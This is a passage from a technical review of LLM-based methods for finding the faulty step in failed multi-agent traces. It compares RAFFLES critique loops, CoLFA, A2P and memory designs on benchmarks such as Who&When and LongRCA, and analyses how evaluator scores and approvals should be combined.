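Overall, the loop found the labelled step in 81 of the 184 traces, and A2P found it in 80. To find that one extra step, the loop used 40,000 more tokens per trace, or about 7.4 million in all. It led A2P by two traces with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and by one with GLM-5.3-Flash, both cheaper models. Its lead was larger on the long traces with Sonnet 5.5, where it found 21 steps, four more than A2P and two more than CoLFA, but with the other two models it tied with A2P on the long traces.

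With Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA correctly diagnosed four more traces than the loop, a difference that is also within the range of chance. With the two cheaper models, the 95% confidence intervals for CoLFA's lead over the best rival on Who&When include zero. The difference in token use is much more certain. With Sonnet 5.5, the loop used 122,000 tokens per correct diagnosis, A2P used 31,000 and CoLFA used 23,000.

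These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Luo and colleagues gave every method on Who&When the correct answer to the agents' question, which Zhu and colleagues withheld. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that providing the correct answer raised step accuracy from 22.7% to 28.1% on their own benchmark, TraceElephant, with GPT-4o reading the whole trace at once. A judge that knows the right museum total can work backwards from the difference between it and the agents' total, which may leave less for a second round to discover. Luo and colleagues also had to rebuild RAFFLES from its description because they found no complete runnable code, and they ran Sonnet 5.5 without extended thinking.

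One round of the RAFFLES loop reads the trace four times, so it should use about four times as many tokens as A2P. In these reruns, it used between 4.0 and 4.2 times as many across both benchmarks and all the models that Luo and colleagues tested. Unless their version gave the evaluators only part of the trace, the loop must have stopped after one round in nearly every case. The newer models, acting as evaluators, apparently gave the first proposal a passing score almost every time, even though more than half of the proposals were wrong.

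If so, the reruns provide little evidence about repeated critique. They show how the structured judge prompt performs when three evaluators approve nearly everything, and most of the loop's cost came from approvals that changed nothing. A higher threshold or stricter evaluators might have made the later rounds matter, but nobody has published that experiment on these models.

### Longer traces

The loop keeps a clearer lead over A2P on a larger and harder benchmark. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs by agents that repair code, operate a terminal, plan trips, use service tools or work on websites. The traces average 156 steps, and half of the labelled steps come at least 48 steps before the end, so in those runs the judge has to find an error whose effects have had a long time to spread. Luo and colleagues supplied no reference answers in this test.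 The table shows their step accuracies in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tokens | GLM-5.3-Flash | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single pass | 1.40 | 52,800 | 1.05 | 52,300 |
| A2P | 13.51 | 53,600 | 16.49 | 52,900 |
| CoLFA's prompt on the whole trace | 17.89 | 52,000 | 19.30 | 51,000 |
| RAFFLES | 18.33 | 215,900 | 21.75 | 212,300 |
| CoLFA | 21.84 | 22,400 | 23.60 | 22,000 |

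The loop found 55 more labelled steps than A2P with DeepSeek and 60 more with GLM. On a benchmark of this size, such a lead is unlikely to be luck. The token counts suggest that it doesn't come from repetition, however, and the middle row suggests where it does come from. Luo and colleagues ran their own judgment prompt on the complete text of every decision step, as a control for their method. This single call came within five traces of the loop with DeepSeek and within 28 with GLM, at a quarter of the cost. Most of the gap between A2P and the loop therefore seems to reflect the wording of the prompt. (The prompt also quotes the failed system's own statement of its outcome, which may help.)

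Reorganising the evidence then raised that prompt's accuracy by about four points and cut the tokens by more than half. But CoLFA can choose only from the steps its code has selected. On LongRCA's multi-agent traces, the selection keeps about half of the steps and includes the labelled one 78.9% of the time. In the other fifth of cases, the model can't give the right answer. At present accuracies, that loss matters less than the benefit of a shorter, better-ordered text.

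RCTA, a method by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, has a component that resembles a small loop. It checks the output's format and the source of the evidence it cites, and asks the model again if something is wrong. On 200 traces, this raised the share of valid outputs from 89% to 97% but changed whether the model picked the correct step in only three traces. A retry after a mechanical check repairs malformed answers but gives the model no new reason to prefer one step to another. RAFFLES' check against the log has the same limitation, except where it catches a miscount.

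The plain single pass is a somewhat suspect baseline. In these reruns it found about 1% of the labelled steps on LongRCA, whereas Zhang, Feng and colleagues obtained 7.6% from a single reading with the slightly older DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the long Who&When traces it scored exactly two out of 58 with each of Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek, GLM and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models of such different strength should not all get the same score. Sonnet 5.5 also identified the right agent in 62% of those traces, so it was often partly right about what went wrong. The common cause may be the prompt, perhaps again because it requires the model to count entries. A large gain over this baseline could therefore mean only that the new method numbers its steps properly.

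### What newer models do without a loop

Better models may reduce the need for a loop. Zheng and colleagues used direct prompting to test five commercial models from 2026 on part of Who&When.

| Model | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.79% | 25.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 35.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.86% | 28.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.03% | 39.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.79% | 35.71% |

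GPT-5.6 Terra exceeds the loop's 2025 results on both sets without any critique, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come within a point of them on the short traces. But the percentages correspond to only 63 short and 28 long traces, and the long ones in this sample average 29 steps instead of 51. Under "direct prompting", the commercial models may also have read the traces step by step rather than in a single reading, because the open-weight models' scores in the same comparison come from the step-by-step method. When traces are long, even a strong recent model still gains from an organised procedure. On LongRCA's 200-trace subset, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the labelled steps in a single reading and 30.0% with the RCTA procedure.

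Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still hold information about which step is the faulty one. They recorded the activations at the last token of each step in seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They then used labelled traces to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish the faulty step from the others. On new traces, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

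For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found 47.62% of the labelled steps in short traces and 28.57% in long ones, while the best of three prompting methods found 14.29% and 7.14%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They narrowed it by strengthening the connection between attention heads that locate the faulty step and those that write the answer. The same model then found 30.16% and 10.71%.

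If the gap is real, it could explain why structured prompts work. Asking for separate arguments may draw out what the model already represents, in which case the model needs a better way to answer more than it needs further rounds. But unlike the prompts, the probes were trained on Who&When labels, so they can pick up patterns specific to the benchmark, such as how often the labelled step is step 1. Qwen's result on short traces is well above what that pattern alone would give, so such patterns probably don't fully explain it. The largest model Zheng and colleagues probed has 7 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the gap exists in the much larger models now used as judges.

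### Limits set by the labels

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and careful people often disagree about the label. For LongRCA, Zhang, Feng and colleagues had 294 traces annotated by more than one person. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of the 1,200 traces it reviewed. A method could therefore score above the annotators' agreement rate, but the 22% score is less surprising given that an annotator working alone would also have missed many of the final labels.

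Some Who&When labels depend on information missing from the trace, which records what each agent wrote but not the prompt and context it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, or about 39 traces, a developer could not reliably identify the faulty step from such a log. Suppose the coding agent in the museum run had used the wrong prices. Without its input, a reader can't tell whether it ignored the current list or never received it, and another round of critique over the same log won't show which happened.

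The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures with the inputs included. Removing the inputs and the description of the system lowered GPT-4o's step accuracy in a single reading from 28% to 16%. Few results in this field show so large an effect from one change. For a team that controls its own agents, recording the inputs will probably help more than a second or third round of critique, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of diagnosis.

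The benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. TraceElephant labels the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account who was responsible for catching the error. If the museum team had included an agent responsible for checking prices, and that agent had let last year's list through at step 4, the fault would be at step 4 under TraceElephant's definition but at step 2, where the old list came in, under Who&When's. A judge could reason perfectly and still score badly because its prompt used the other benchmark's definition. Even with a shared definition, TraceElephant's three annotators agreed only moderately at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

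A more radical view is that many failures have no single correct diagnosis. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 traces and marked every step they considered responsible for the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, the experts disagree because one expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks it acceptable to start with code.

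They conclude that the low scores in earlier work come from benchmarks with a single label, not from weak models. To test this, they ran each model three times and compared its ranking of steps with the experts' ranking, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. On traces from the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On traces from automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. The models clearly do better than chance, but a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of room for error on long traces, so the conclusion goes further than the data. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, which alone would produce more disagreement than asking them to find the decisive fault.

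Label noise of this size makes small differences between methods nearly meaningless. With Sonnet 5.5, the loop and A2P are one trace apart on a benchmark where about 39 traces may not contain enough evidence to determine the right answer. The loop's 29-trace gap over a plain single pass and its lead over A2P on LongRCA are much harder to attribute to label noise.

The same experiments suggest that the loop's extra calls could instead go to different models. When In and colleagues combined one answer from each of three models, the resulting ranking scored between 0.479 and 0.496 on the hand-designed system, compared with at most 0.440 for three answers from a single model. RAFFLES uses its four calls per round on one model in four roles, and none of these studies compares it with four independent diagnoses from different models at the same price.

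## What should the loop remember from earlier rounds and earlier cases?

The history is the stored results of earlier rounds. It shows the judge which candidates have already failed, so that it need not propose them again. It also shows why they failed, which may point to a better candidate. In the museum run where a checking agent replaces the old prices at step 4, a low score for step 2 gives the judge a reason to try another step, and the critique helps it choose which one.

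A program could prevent repetition more simply by refusing any step the judge has already proposed. But this would also exclude a correct step whose first explanation was too vague to pass.

### Five kinds of history

Suppose the judge proposes step 2 in round 1, and in round 2 it proposes step 8, where the wrong total appears. The table shows what the judge could receive in round 3.

| History | What the judge receives besides the trace |
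|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing. |
| Full transcript | Everything the judge and the evaluators wrote in both rounds, including the judge's arguments for steps 2 and 8. |
| Scores and critiques | 315 points, because the team had the current prices from step 4. 300 points, because step 8 only reports a total calculated earlier. |
| Best candidate so far | Step 2 with its explanation, score and critique, and nothing about step 8. |
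| Structured record | Old price list: last year's date counts for it, the replacement at step 4 against it. Wrong headcount: nobody has checked it yet. |

RAFFLES keeps the scores and critiques from earlier rounds. Without any memory, a judge with greedy decoding would propose step 2 in every round, and a judge that samples at random would make an independent attempt each time.

A loop can also combine different kinds of memory. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (2026) describes a neural network design system that keeps its best program and its last five attempts, recording each attempt as a problem, a suggested improvement and the result. The limit keeps the input short, but the system can repeat a mistake after the record of it is dropped. A loop of three rounds would not reach the five-attempt limit.

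Scores and critiques add little to the judge's input, but a literal transcript that copies the inputs of all four model calls into the history would add about 75,000 tokens per round on an average long Who&When trace.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and what came after

Two 2023 methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, established the practice of returning criticism to a model as text. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it, and revises it with the criticism in its input. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) writes this kind of loop as two steps. The critique c comes from p(c | x₀, R), where x₀ is the draft and R a set of criteria, and the revision x′ comes from p(x′ | x₀, c). The loop changes the model's input but not its weights. Reflexion stores a model's written reflections on earlier attempts in a memory buffer, according to the summary in *Remember When It Matters*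 (2026).

Later work found that a model can repeat a failed answer even when that answer and correct feedback on it are in its context. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise short texts until they met conditions such as an exact word count. After each attempt, software reported every remaining violation. The models had up to eight revisions and kept their earlier drafts and the feedback in context. Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of condition, contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft.

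To test whether the history contributed to the repetition, Jiang and colleagues took 203 points at which a model had begun to repeat itself and continued from each one twice, once with the full dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. Removing the older dialogue increased how often the next attempt broke out of the repetition by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from about 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM.

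In 868 further cases with other models and conditions, removing the older dialogue changed the rate of escape by between −61 and +36 points. Clearing the history therefore does not always help, and a judge that proposes a different step in the next round has not necessarily made progress.

There seems to be no published experiment on fault diagnosis that varies only the loop's history. The closest comparisons of several kinds of history come from other tasks. *LabBook* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes programs for optimisation problems, tests them and tries again. The system keeps a running record of its experiments and can retrieve the details of any earlier one. The table shows the scores for a geometry problem and a delivery-routing problem with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30 iterations. Higher scores are better.

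| What the model could use | Geometry | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Record, no retrieval | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Retrieval, no lasting record | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| Record, latest experiment and best program so far | 0.899 | 0.794 |
| Every earlier program and its evaluation | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Record and retrieval | 0.945 | 0.994 |

On these two problems, the record was useless without the details behind it. Supplying everything worked fairly well, but across all nine problems in the study it cost more than twice as much as the complete system and did not improve the average result. The best program so far was a poor substitute for retrieval on the routing problem, and it would probably be a worse one in diagnosis, where the "best" candidate is only the one the evaluators rated highest.

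A summary also did better than a full history in *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), where a model redraws scientific diagrams in response to feedback. Final quality was 61.2 with a text summary of earlier versions, 58.9 with the full history and 58.0 with only the latest image. The full history used 37.1% more input tokens than the summary. It made the model slightly more likely to keep following earlier requests, but worse at meeting the current one.

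Memory may matter little in a short loop. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) tests a system that rewrites software tool documentation for agents. The versions with and without memory performed similarly for two rounds, but then the one without memory largely stopped improving. On one of the two measures, the relative advantage of memory grew from 4% after the first round to 76% after the fifth. If diagnosis followed the same pattern, RAFFLES's usual three rounds would end just as memory began to help.

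### Anchoring on the first candidate

A history can also make the judge stick with its first idea. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of root cause analysis in cloud systems, calls a diagnosis anchored when the model offers fewer than two reasonable alternatives and goes straight to a definite cause, despite having the chance to explore others.

The order of the evidence alone can produce a similar effect. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on simulated patients with two conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, even though both were equally severe and the prompt warned it not to stop at one diagnosis. The history in a judge and evaluator loop also starts with the first candidate, and on long traces that candidate tends to be too early.

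A model's own earlier words can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) collects conversations about mathematics, coding and other subjects in which models, including GPT-5.2, carried errors from their earlier answers into later ones. Leaving the earlier answers out of the input avoided the problem in these conversations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) explains that an early misreading stays in the context, so the model returns to it even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it.

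This gives some support to leaving the judge's explanations out of the history, as the published RAFFLES algorithm does. But users in those conversations added information as they went, whereas a judge rereads the same trace.

Leaving out the explanations doesn't prevent wrong critiques from misleading the judge. Suppose the judge correctly proposed step 5, the wrong headcount, in round 1, but an evaluator misread a later message as correcting the headcount. The history would then contain a false reason to avoid the right answer, and nobody would check that reason again unless the judge proposed step 5 anyway.

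*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) gives a small example of how a stored mistake can affect later answers. A grading model solved each task once, and an optimiser then improved its own candidates by comparing them with that solution. The method worked perfectly on one task, where the stored solution was correct. On another task the stored solution was wrong, and in one of two runs the candidates settled at exactly the same score as that solution on a separate set of tests.

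### Keeping rival explanations open

A structured record can counter anchoring by keeping the alternatives listed throughout the diagnosis. *Diagnosing with Insights* applies this idea to agent failures by keeping several possible failure modes until the final selection. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, go further with a machine-troubleshooting system that lists possible causes, updates a weight for each as the user answers questions, and adds a new cause only if an answer supports it. A separate model call diagnoses the fault from the same answers, without access to the list or the weights. If the two diagnoses disagree, the system asks a question that might resolve the disagreement.

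On 100 cases from technical forums, the system's final diagnoses averaged 79.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 for a simpler method that also asked questions. Removing the structured investigation lowered the system's score to the same 72.8, although that change also removed some reasoning along with the record. Turning off the weight updates instead lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

The best cause on the system's list averaged 89.2, so the list often contained a better answer than the one the system chose. A method based on Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, recorded 21 causes per case. The best of these averaged 84.0, but the method's final choice averaged only 61.5. Remembering many candidates helps only if the system can choose among them. Keeping a record also doesn't stop a system from accepting a wrong suggestion. When Marozzo and Liò added a user's plausible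 but wrong guess to ten cases, the system adopted it in two.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built a more elaborate record for incidents in a large data centre. The evidence consists of measurements from machines and networks, not traces of agents. A coordinating model proposes two to four hypotheses and divides each into claims that specialist models can check. For a hypothesis that a flood of connections overloaded a server, one claim might be that the connections rose before the load did. A specialist reports that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and gives its confidence. The program multiplies the confidence by 1.5, 1 or 0.75 according to the claim's priority, and ranks the hypotheses by

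Score(h) = Σ [support(c) − contradiction(c)], summed over the claims c of hypothesis h.

The record also lists unresolved conflicts, evidence that could distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and checks to make next. A diagnosis can therefore end as "resolved", "provisionally resolved" or "stalled", or as needing more evidence.

Repeated assessments of the same claim add to the score, so it partly reflects how much checking took place. In one case, the leading hypothesis reached 67.27 while both rivals were below zero, yet it ended as stalled because a check to tell the hypotheses apart was missing. Another case ended as resolved with a score of 18.73.

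Bi and colleagues tested the system on 66 real incidents and had GPT-5.4 score the final answer and the process separately. GPT-5.4 compared the answers with accounts written by the site's engineers. The outcome score weights correctness at 40%, evidence and causal coherence at 25% each, and usefulness for action at 10%. The process score is the average of five marks, for use of evidence, handling of alternatives, handling of contradictions, traceability and treatment of uncertainty.

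| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Process score | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Completed diagnoses | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Time per case | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |
| Tokens per case | 154,000 | 218,000 |

Part of the gain in process score is expected, because the measure rewards the kinds of information the record is designed to store. The gain in outcome score is more interesting, but it is just under two standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The two scores also aren't fully separate, because GPT-5.4 saw a summary of the alternatives and conflicts when it scored the outcome, and it could give partial credit for a well-supported alternative that the final answer had not adopted.

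It is also unclear whether keeping rival hypotheses open produced the gain. In a test on ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses raised the outcome score from 53.6 to 55.8, while removing the assessment of claims lowered it to 45.9. Scores varied by about 20 points from case to case, so ten incidents are too few to settle the question. If the result holds, checking specific claims matters more than keeping a list of rivals.

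Two of the published cases show that the record can keep a rival explanation open, but only if it has already been proposed. In the stalled case, the version without the record confidently diagnosed a saturated disk. The full system favoured a flood of connections, which agrees with the engineers' account, and kept the disk as an alternative. In the resolved case, the full system diagnosed disk writes as the cause, whereas the engineers identified a burst of incoming traffic. The record showed no important conflicts. Its two rival hypotheses concerned processor use and memory swapping, and nobody had proposed traffic as the cause.

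### Looking at related cases together

Evidence missing from one case may be present in another. If last year's price list has no date, an evaluator that reads only the museum trace can't tell that the prices are old. A second trace in which the same team found the current prices would show that they are.

*JAF*, short for "Judge Agent Forest" (Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026), gives the checker this kind of comparison. The judge, the paper's term for the evaluator, reviews another model's answer and either accepts it or sends it back with a critique. The judge's input also includes a few related cases and the answers proposed for them. The program chooses new related cases in each round, so a correction in one case can influence a second case and, through it, a third.

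They tested the method on 315 cloud assets, such as virtual machines, each with between 1 and 54 suspected misconfigurations. The model had to identify which software needed the suspicious settings. For each answer, the evaluator received four other cases whose answers named at least one of the same software components, and four chosen at random from the rest. The comparison system used the same model, the same number of rounds and the same prompts for proposing answers, but its evaluator received one asset at a time.

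Garg and colleagues scored each final answer by having the same model review it ten times, with different neighbours each time, and recording how often the model accepted it. After five rounds with the isolated evaluator, acceptance rates varied widely, and many were between 0.3 and 0.7. With related cases, many more were close to 1. Five more rounds improved the isolated evaluator's results, though they still varied widely, and barely changed the results with related cases. Garg and colleagues conclude that related cases produce better answers in fewer rounds.

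That conclusion needs human labels, which the experiment lacks. The final reviews also included related cases, so they may have favoured answers that the first model had already adjusted to match their neighbours. If all the answers in a group shared a mistake, their agreement would look like accuracy. Garg and colleagues describe this danger in Batch-of-Thought, a similar method that reviews small batches of questions together. It did slightly worse than separate review in mathematics, where several answers could contain the same error and appear to confirm one another.

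### Learning from old failures

*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about memory of past cases in fault diagnosis. It turns labelled failures into short descriptions of typical errors, including the circumstances in which they arise and signs to look for. Given a new trace, the program retrieves the most similar descriptions and adds them to the judge's prompt. The judge still makes its diagnosis in a single pass, so the paper doesn't test memory across rounds.

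On Who&When, the descriptions raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 18.3% to 38.1% on the short traces and from 8.6% to 17.2% on the long ones. The cost of diagnosing the long set rose only from $0.86 to $0.89. Other models gained less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got one fewer short trace right. Supplying whole past traces was much less useful. With Qwen 2.5 7B, whole past traces raised accuracy on the long traces from 3.5% to 5.2%, while the descriptions raised it to 12.1%. On the short traces, whole past traces lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 15.9%.

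Yu and colleagues withheld the description derived from the trace under test, but the others came from the same benchmark and could have conveyed how its traces are labelled. This is less worrying because descriptions from the long-trace half of the benchmark still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the short-trace half from 31.8% to 36.5%. That was about two thirds of the gain from short-trace descriptions.

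Some of the benefit doesn't depend on remembering the right case. Without any descriptions, GPT-5 found five of the 58 labelled steps in the long traces. It found seven when Yu and colleagues gave it five descriptions chosen at random, and ten when they gave it the matching ones. Even an irrelevant description may show the judge what kinds of error to look for.

A remembered case can also mislead. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examines 76 programming tasks that an agent without memory solved in all three attempts. Across five memory systems, manual inspection found 115 failed runs on these tasks in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agents tended to follow the remembered solution without checking whether it suited the new task. A judge that had learned from earlier museum runs to suspect old price lists could make the same mistake and blame step 2 in a run where somebody had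 replaced the list.

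## How are several confidence scores combined, and what is the total worth?

At the end of a round, the program must use several scores to decide whether to accept the candidate or ask the judge for another. RAFFLES adds the scores and accepts any total above 350. Other rules would also work, and they can lead to different diagnoses from the same scores.

In the museum run, a checking agent replaces the old prices at step 4, and the planning agent then writes down three visitors instead of four. Suppose the judge proposes two candidates. The first is step 2, the old price list, which two evaluators score at 100 and the third at 51 because it only partly noticed the replacement. The second is step 5, the wrong headcount and the decisive fault, which all three score at 83. Both candidates match the log, which adds 100 points to each sum.

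| Rule | Step 2 (100, 100, 51) | Step 5 (83, 83, 83) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the log check | 351 | 349 | Step 2 |
| Minimum | 51 | 83 | Step 5 |
| Product | 51% | 57% | Step 5 |
| Weighted vote | 2.51 | 2.49 | Step 2 |
| Bayesian update | 100% | 99% | Step 2 |

RAFFLES would accept step 2 and reject step 5. Despite the high total of 351 out of 400, the third evaluator rated the chance that the mistake had stayed uncorrected as only slightly better than even. If someone did correct it, the diagnosis is wrong even if the other two conditions hold.

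The weighted vote treats each score as a vote for the step, so it makes the same mistake as the sum. The product and the Bayesian update both treat the scores as probabilities and assume independence, but they give very different results for step 5. The product assumes that the evaluators answered three different questions that all need a yes, so it gives 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.57. The update assumes that they gave three opinions on the same question. It starts from even odds, multiplies by 83/17 three times, and gives 99%. A single score of 100 makes the update's result certain, as it does for step 2. The RAFFLES evaluators answer different questions, so the product fits better.

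The sum has a better justification than the table suggests, though. If the three scores are true probabilities, the chance that at least one condition fails can't exceed the sum of the three separate chances of failure. The chance that all three conditions hold is therefore at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

whether or not the conditions are independent. For a candidate that matches the log, this is the total minus 300, read as a percentage. A total above 350 guarantees that the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong, whether or not Zhu and colleagues chose the number for that reason. Step 2 has a probability of exactly 51%, and step 5 has one somewhere between 49% and 83%. The sum ranks the two by their worst cases.

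Averaging over separate requirements has the same weakness outside fault diagnosis. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, using the requirements its employees have to meet. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements.

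Taking the minimum score, or requiring a pass on every condition, avoids this but makes the loop depend on its most erratic evaluator. If each of three evaluators wrongly fails a sound argument one time in five, a correct diagnosis passes all three only 51% of the time. With a sum, two high scores can outweigh one evaluator's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sum and add a floor, such as 70 points, for each condition. That floor would have stopped step 2, though step 5 would still have missed the threshold by two points.

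Some systems don't average scores when findings conflict. You et al. describe one that takes a majority vote over labels from many models and settles persistent conflicts by severity. In diagnosis, the equivalent would be to reject a candidate outright on the basis of one well-supported objection, such as a quotation of the message that corrected the prices.

### Does a stated 83 mean 83%?

The probabilities in the table are reliable only if the confidence scores behind them are. A model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. When scores are calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses given 80% confidence are correct. Checking calibration means grouping diagnoses from labelled traces by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. If only half the diagnoses in the 80% group are correct, their scores are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

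No one seems to have published a test of this kind for the evaluators in a fault diagnosis loop, but the lower bound above allows an indirect one. If the three scores were calibrated probabilities, more than half of the accepted diagnoses would have to be right.

When Luo and colleagues reran RAFFLES, it seems to have accepted almost every first proposal. But only 44% of its diagnoses matched the label on Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and only 18 to 22% did on LongRCA Bench with two cheaper models. If their rebuilt version kept the threshold of 350, the evaluators' scores on LongRCA Bench overstated the chance of being right by at least 28 points.

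Wrong labels could explain part of that gap, since annotators working alone often chose different steps. But to explain all of it, the labels would have to be wrong in more than a quarter of all traces, and specifically in traces where the loop was right. A more likely explanation is that the prompt requires a score for the judge's argument rather than its conclusion.

A team with labelled traces could replace each total with the measured success rate of past diagnoses with similar totals. These rates would be rough with few traces. Dividing the 58 long traces of Who&When into five bands by total leaves about 12 per band, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If a loop gives right and wrong diagnoses the same totals, the correction would show that the totals are useless but could not fix them.

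Agreement between evaluators can't replace this test. You et al. point out that consensus or a stable answer may be a sensible signal to stop checking, but it doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated.

### What an approval is worth

Another approach is to ignore the numbers and use only whether each checker passed the diagnosis. Two error rates then describe a checker. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, define them for loops that repair plans in mathematics, code and tool use, but the definitions apply to diagnoses without any change. The false acceptance rate, ρ₀, is the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer. The false rejection rate, ρ₁, is the probability that it fails a right one. Its discrimination is

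J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁,

which is also the difference between its pass rates on right and wrong answers. A checker that passes 90% of both has a J of zero, and a hundred approvals from it would mean nothing.

To find out what several votes are worth, let π be the probability that the diagnosis is right before anyone votes. M checkers vote, and S of them approve. If the diagnosis is right, each approves with probability 1 − ρ₁ and rejects with probability ρ₁, so independent checkers produce these votes with a probability proportional to (1 − ρ₁)^S ρ₁^(M−S). If it is wrong, the corresponding expression is ρ₀^S (1 − ρ₀)^(M−S). Bayes's rule weighs the two cases by their prior probabilities:

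P(right | S approvals) = π(1 − ρ₁)^S ρ₁^(M−S) / [π(1 − ρ₁)^S ρ₁^(M−S) + (1 − π)ρ₀^S (1 − ρ₀)^(M−S)].

With a prior of 0.5, a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.2, three independent approvals have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the diagnosis is right and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is wrong. The posterior probability that the diagnosis is right is therefore 0.512 / 0.539, or about 0.95. The next table gives the other outcomes and repeats the calculation for a prior of 0.2, which is closer to how often a judge finds the labelled step in a long trace.

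| Approvals out of three | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong before any checks, one approval from a single checker raises the probability that it is right to 0.73. Two approvals and one rejection give a lower probability, because these checkers pass right diagnoses fairly reliably, which makes a rejection stronger evidence than an approval. When the judge is usually wrong, a two-to-one majority isn't enough to make its diagnosis likely.

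The prior matters so much because wrong proposals outnumber right ones. If 20 of 100 diagnoses are right, one such checker passes 16 of them and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Its pass rate is 40%, twice the share of diagnoses that are right. Wu and colleagues write this relation as pass rate = ρ₀ + JQ, where Q is the share of right answers, and warn against using the pass rate to measure quality.

J alone doesn't determine how strongly an approval supports a diagnosis either. The checker in the example has a J of 0.5, and so does a checker that rejects half of all correct diagnoses and never approves a wrong one, but a single approval from the second checker would prove the diagnosis correct. For a loop that stops at the first approval, a low false acceptance rate matters more than a low false rejection rate, as long as its users accept extra rounds.

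The reruns of RAFFLES also suggest an upper limit for J. Suppose 44% of the first proposals on Who&When were right and the loop accepted 95% of all first proposals. Then it accepted at least 91% of the wrong ones. Treated as a single checker, the three evaluators and the threshold have a J of at most 0.09, and a pass raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 44% to at most 46%. The 95% is a guess from token counts, but any figure near it leads to the same conclusion.

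### Three approvals of three different things

The posterior of 0.95 requires three votes on the same question. In RAFFLES, each evaluator checks a different condition, and a wrong diagnosis may fail only one of them. In the museum run, step 2 was a mistake and was the first one, so two evaluators would be correct to approve their part of the argument, and only the third could catch the error.

Suppose each evaluator has the error rates above and makes its errors independently. If the diagnosis is right, all three approve with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If it fails exactly one condition, two evaluators are judging conditions that hold and one is judging a condition that fails, so all three approve with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192. With an even prior between these two cases, the posterior probability that the diagnosis is right is 0.512 / 0.704, or 0.73. That is the same as for one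 approval, because the other two evaluators are equally likely to approve in both cases and so add no evidence.

This is a drawback of dividing up the work, but an evaluator with one narrow question may answer it more accurately than one that judges the whole diagnosis, and a critique of one condition is easier to act on. A loop with specialised evaluators should use its extra calls on the condition that wrong diagnoses usually fail. If most of the judge's errors on long traces come from blaming early mistakes that somebody later corrected, a second opinion on whether the mistake was corrected would be worth more than the other two evaluators' approvals.

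### Measuring the error rates

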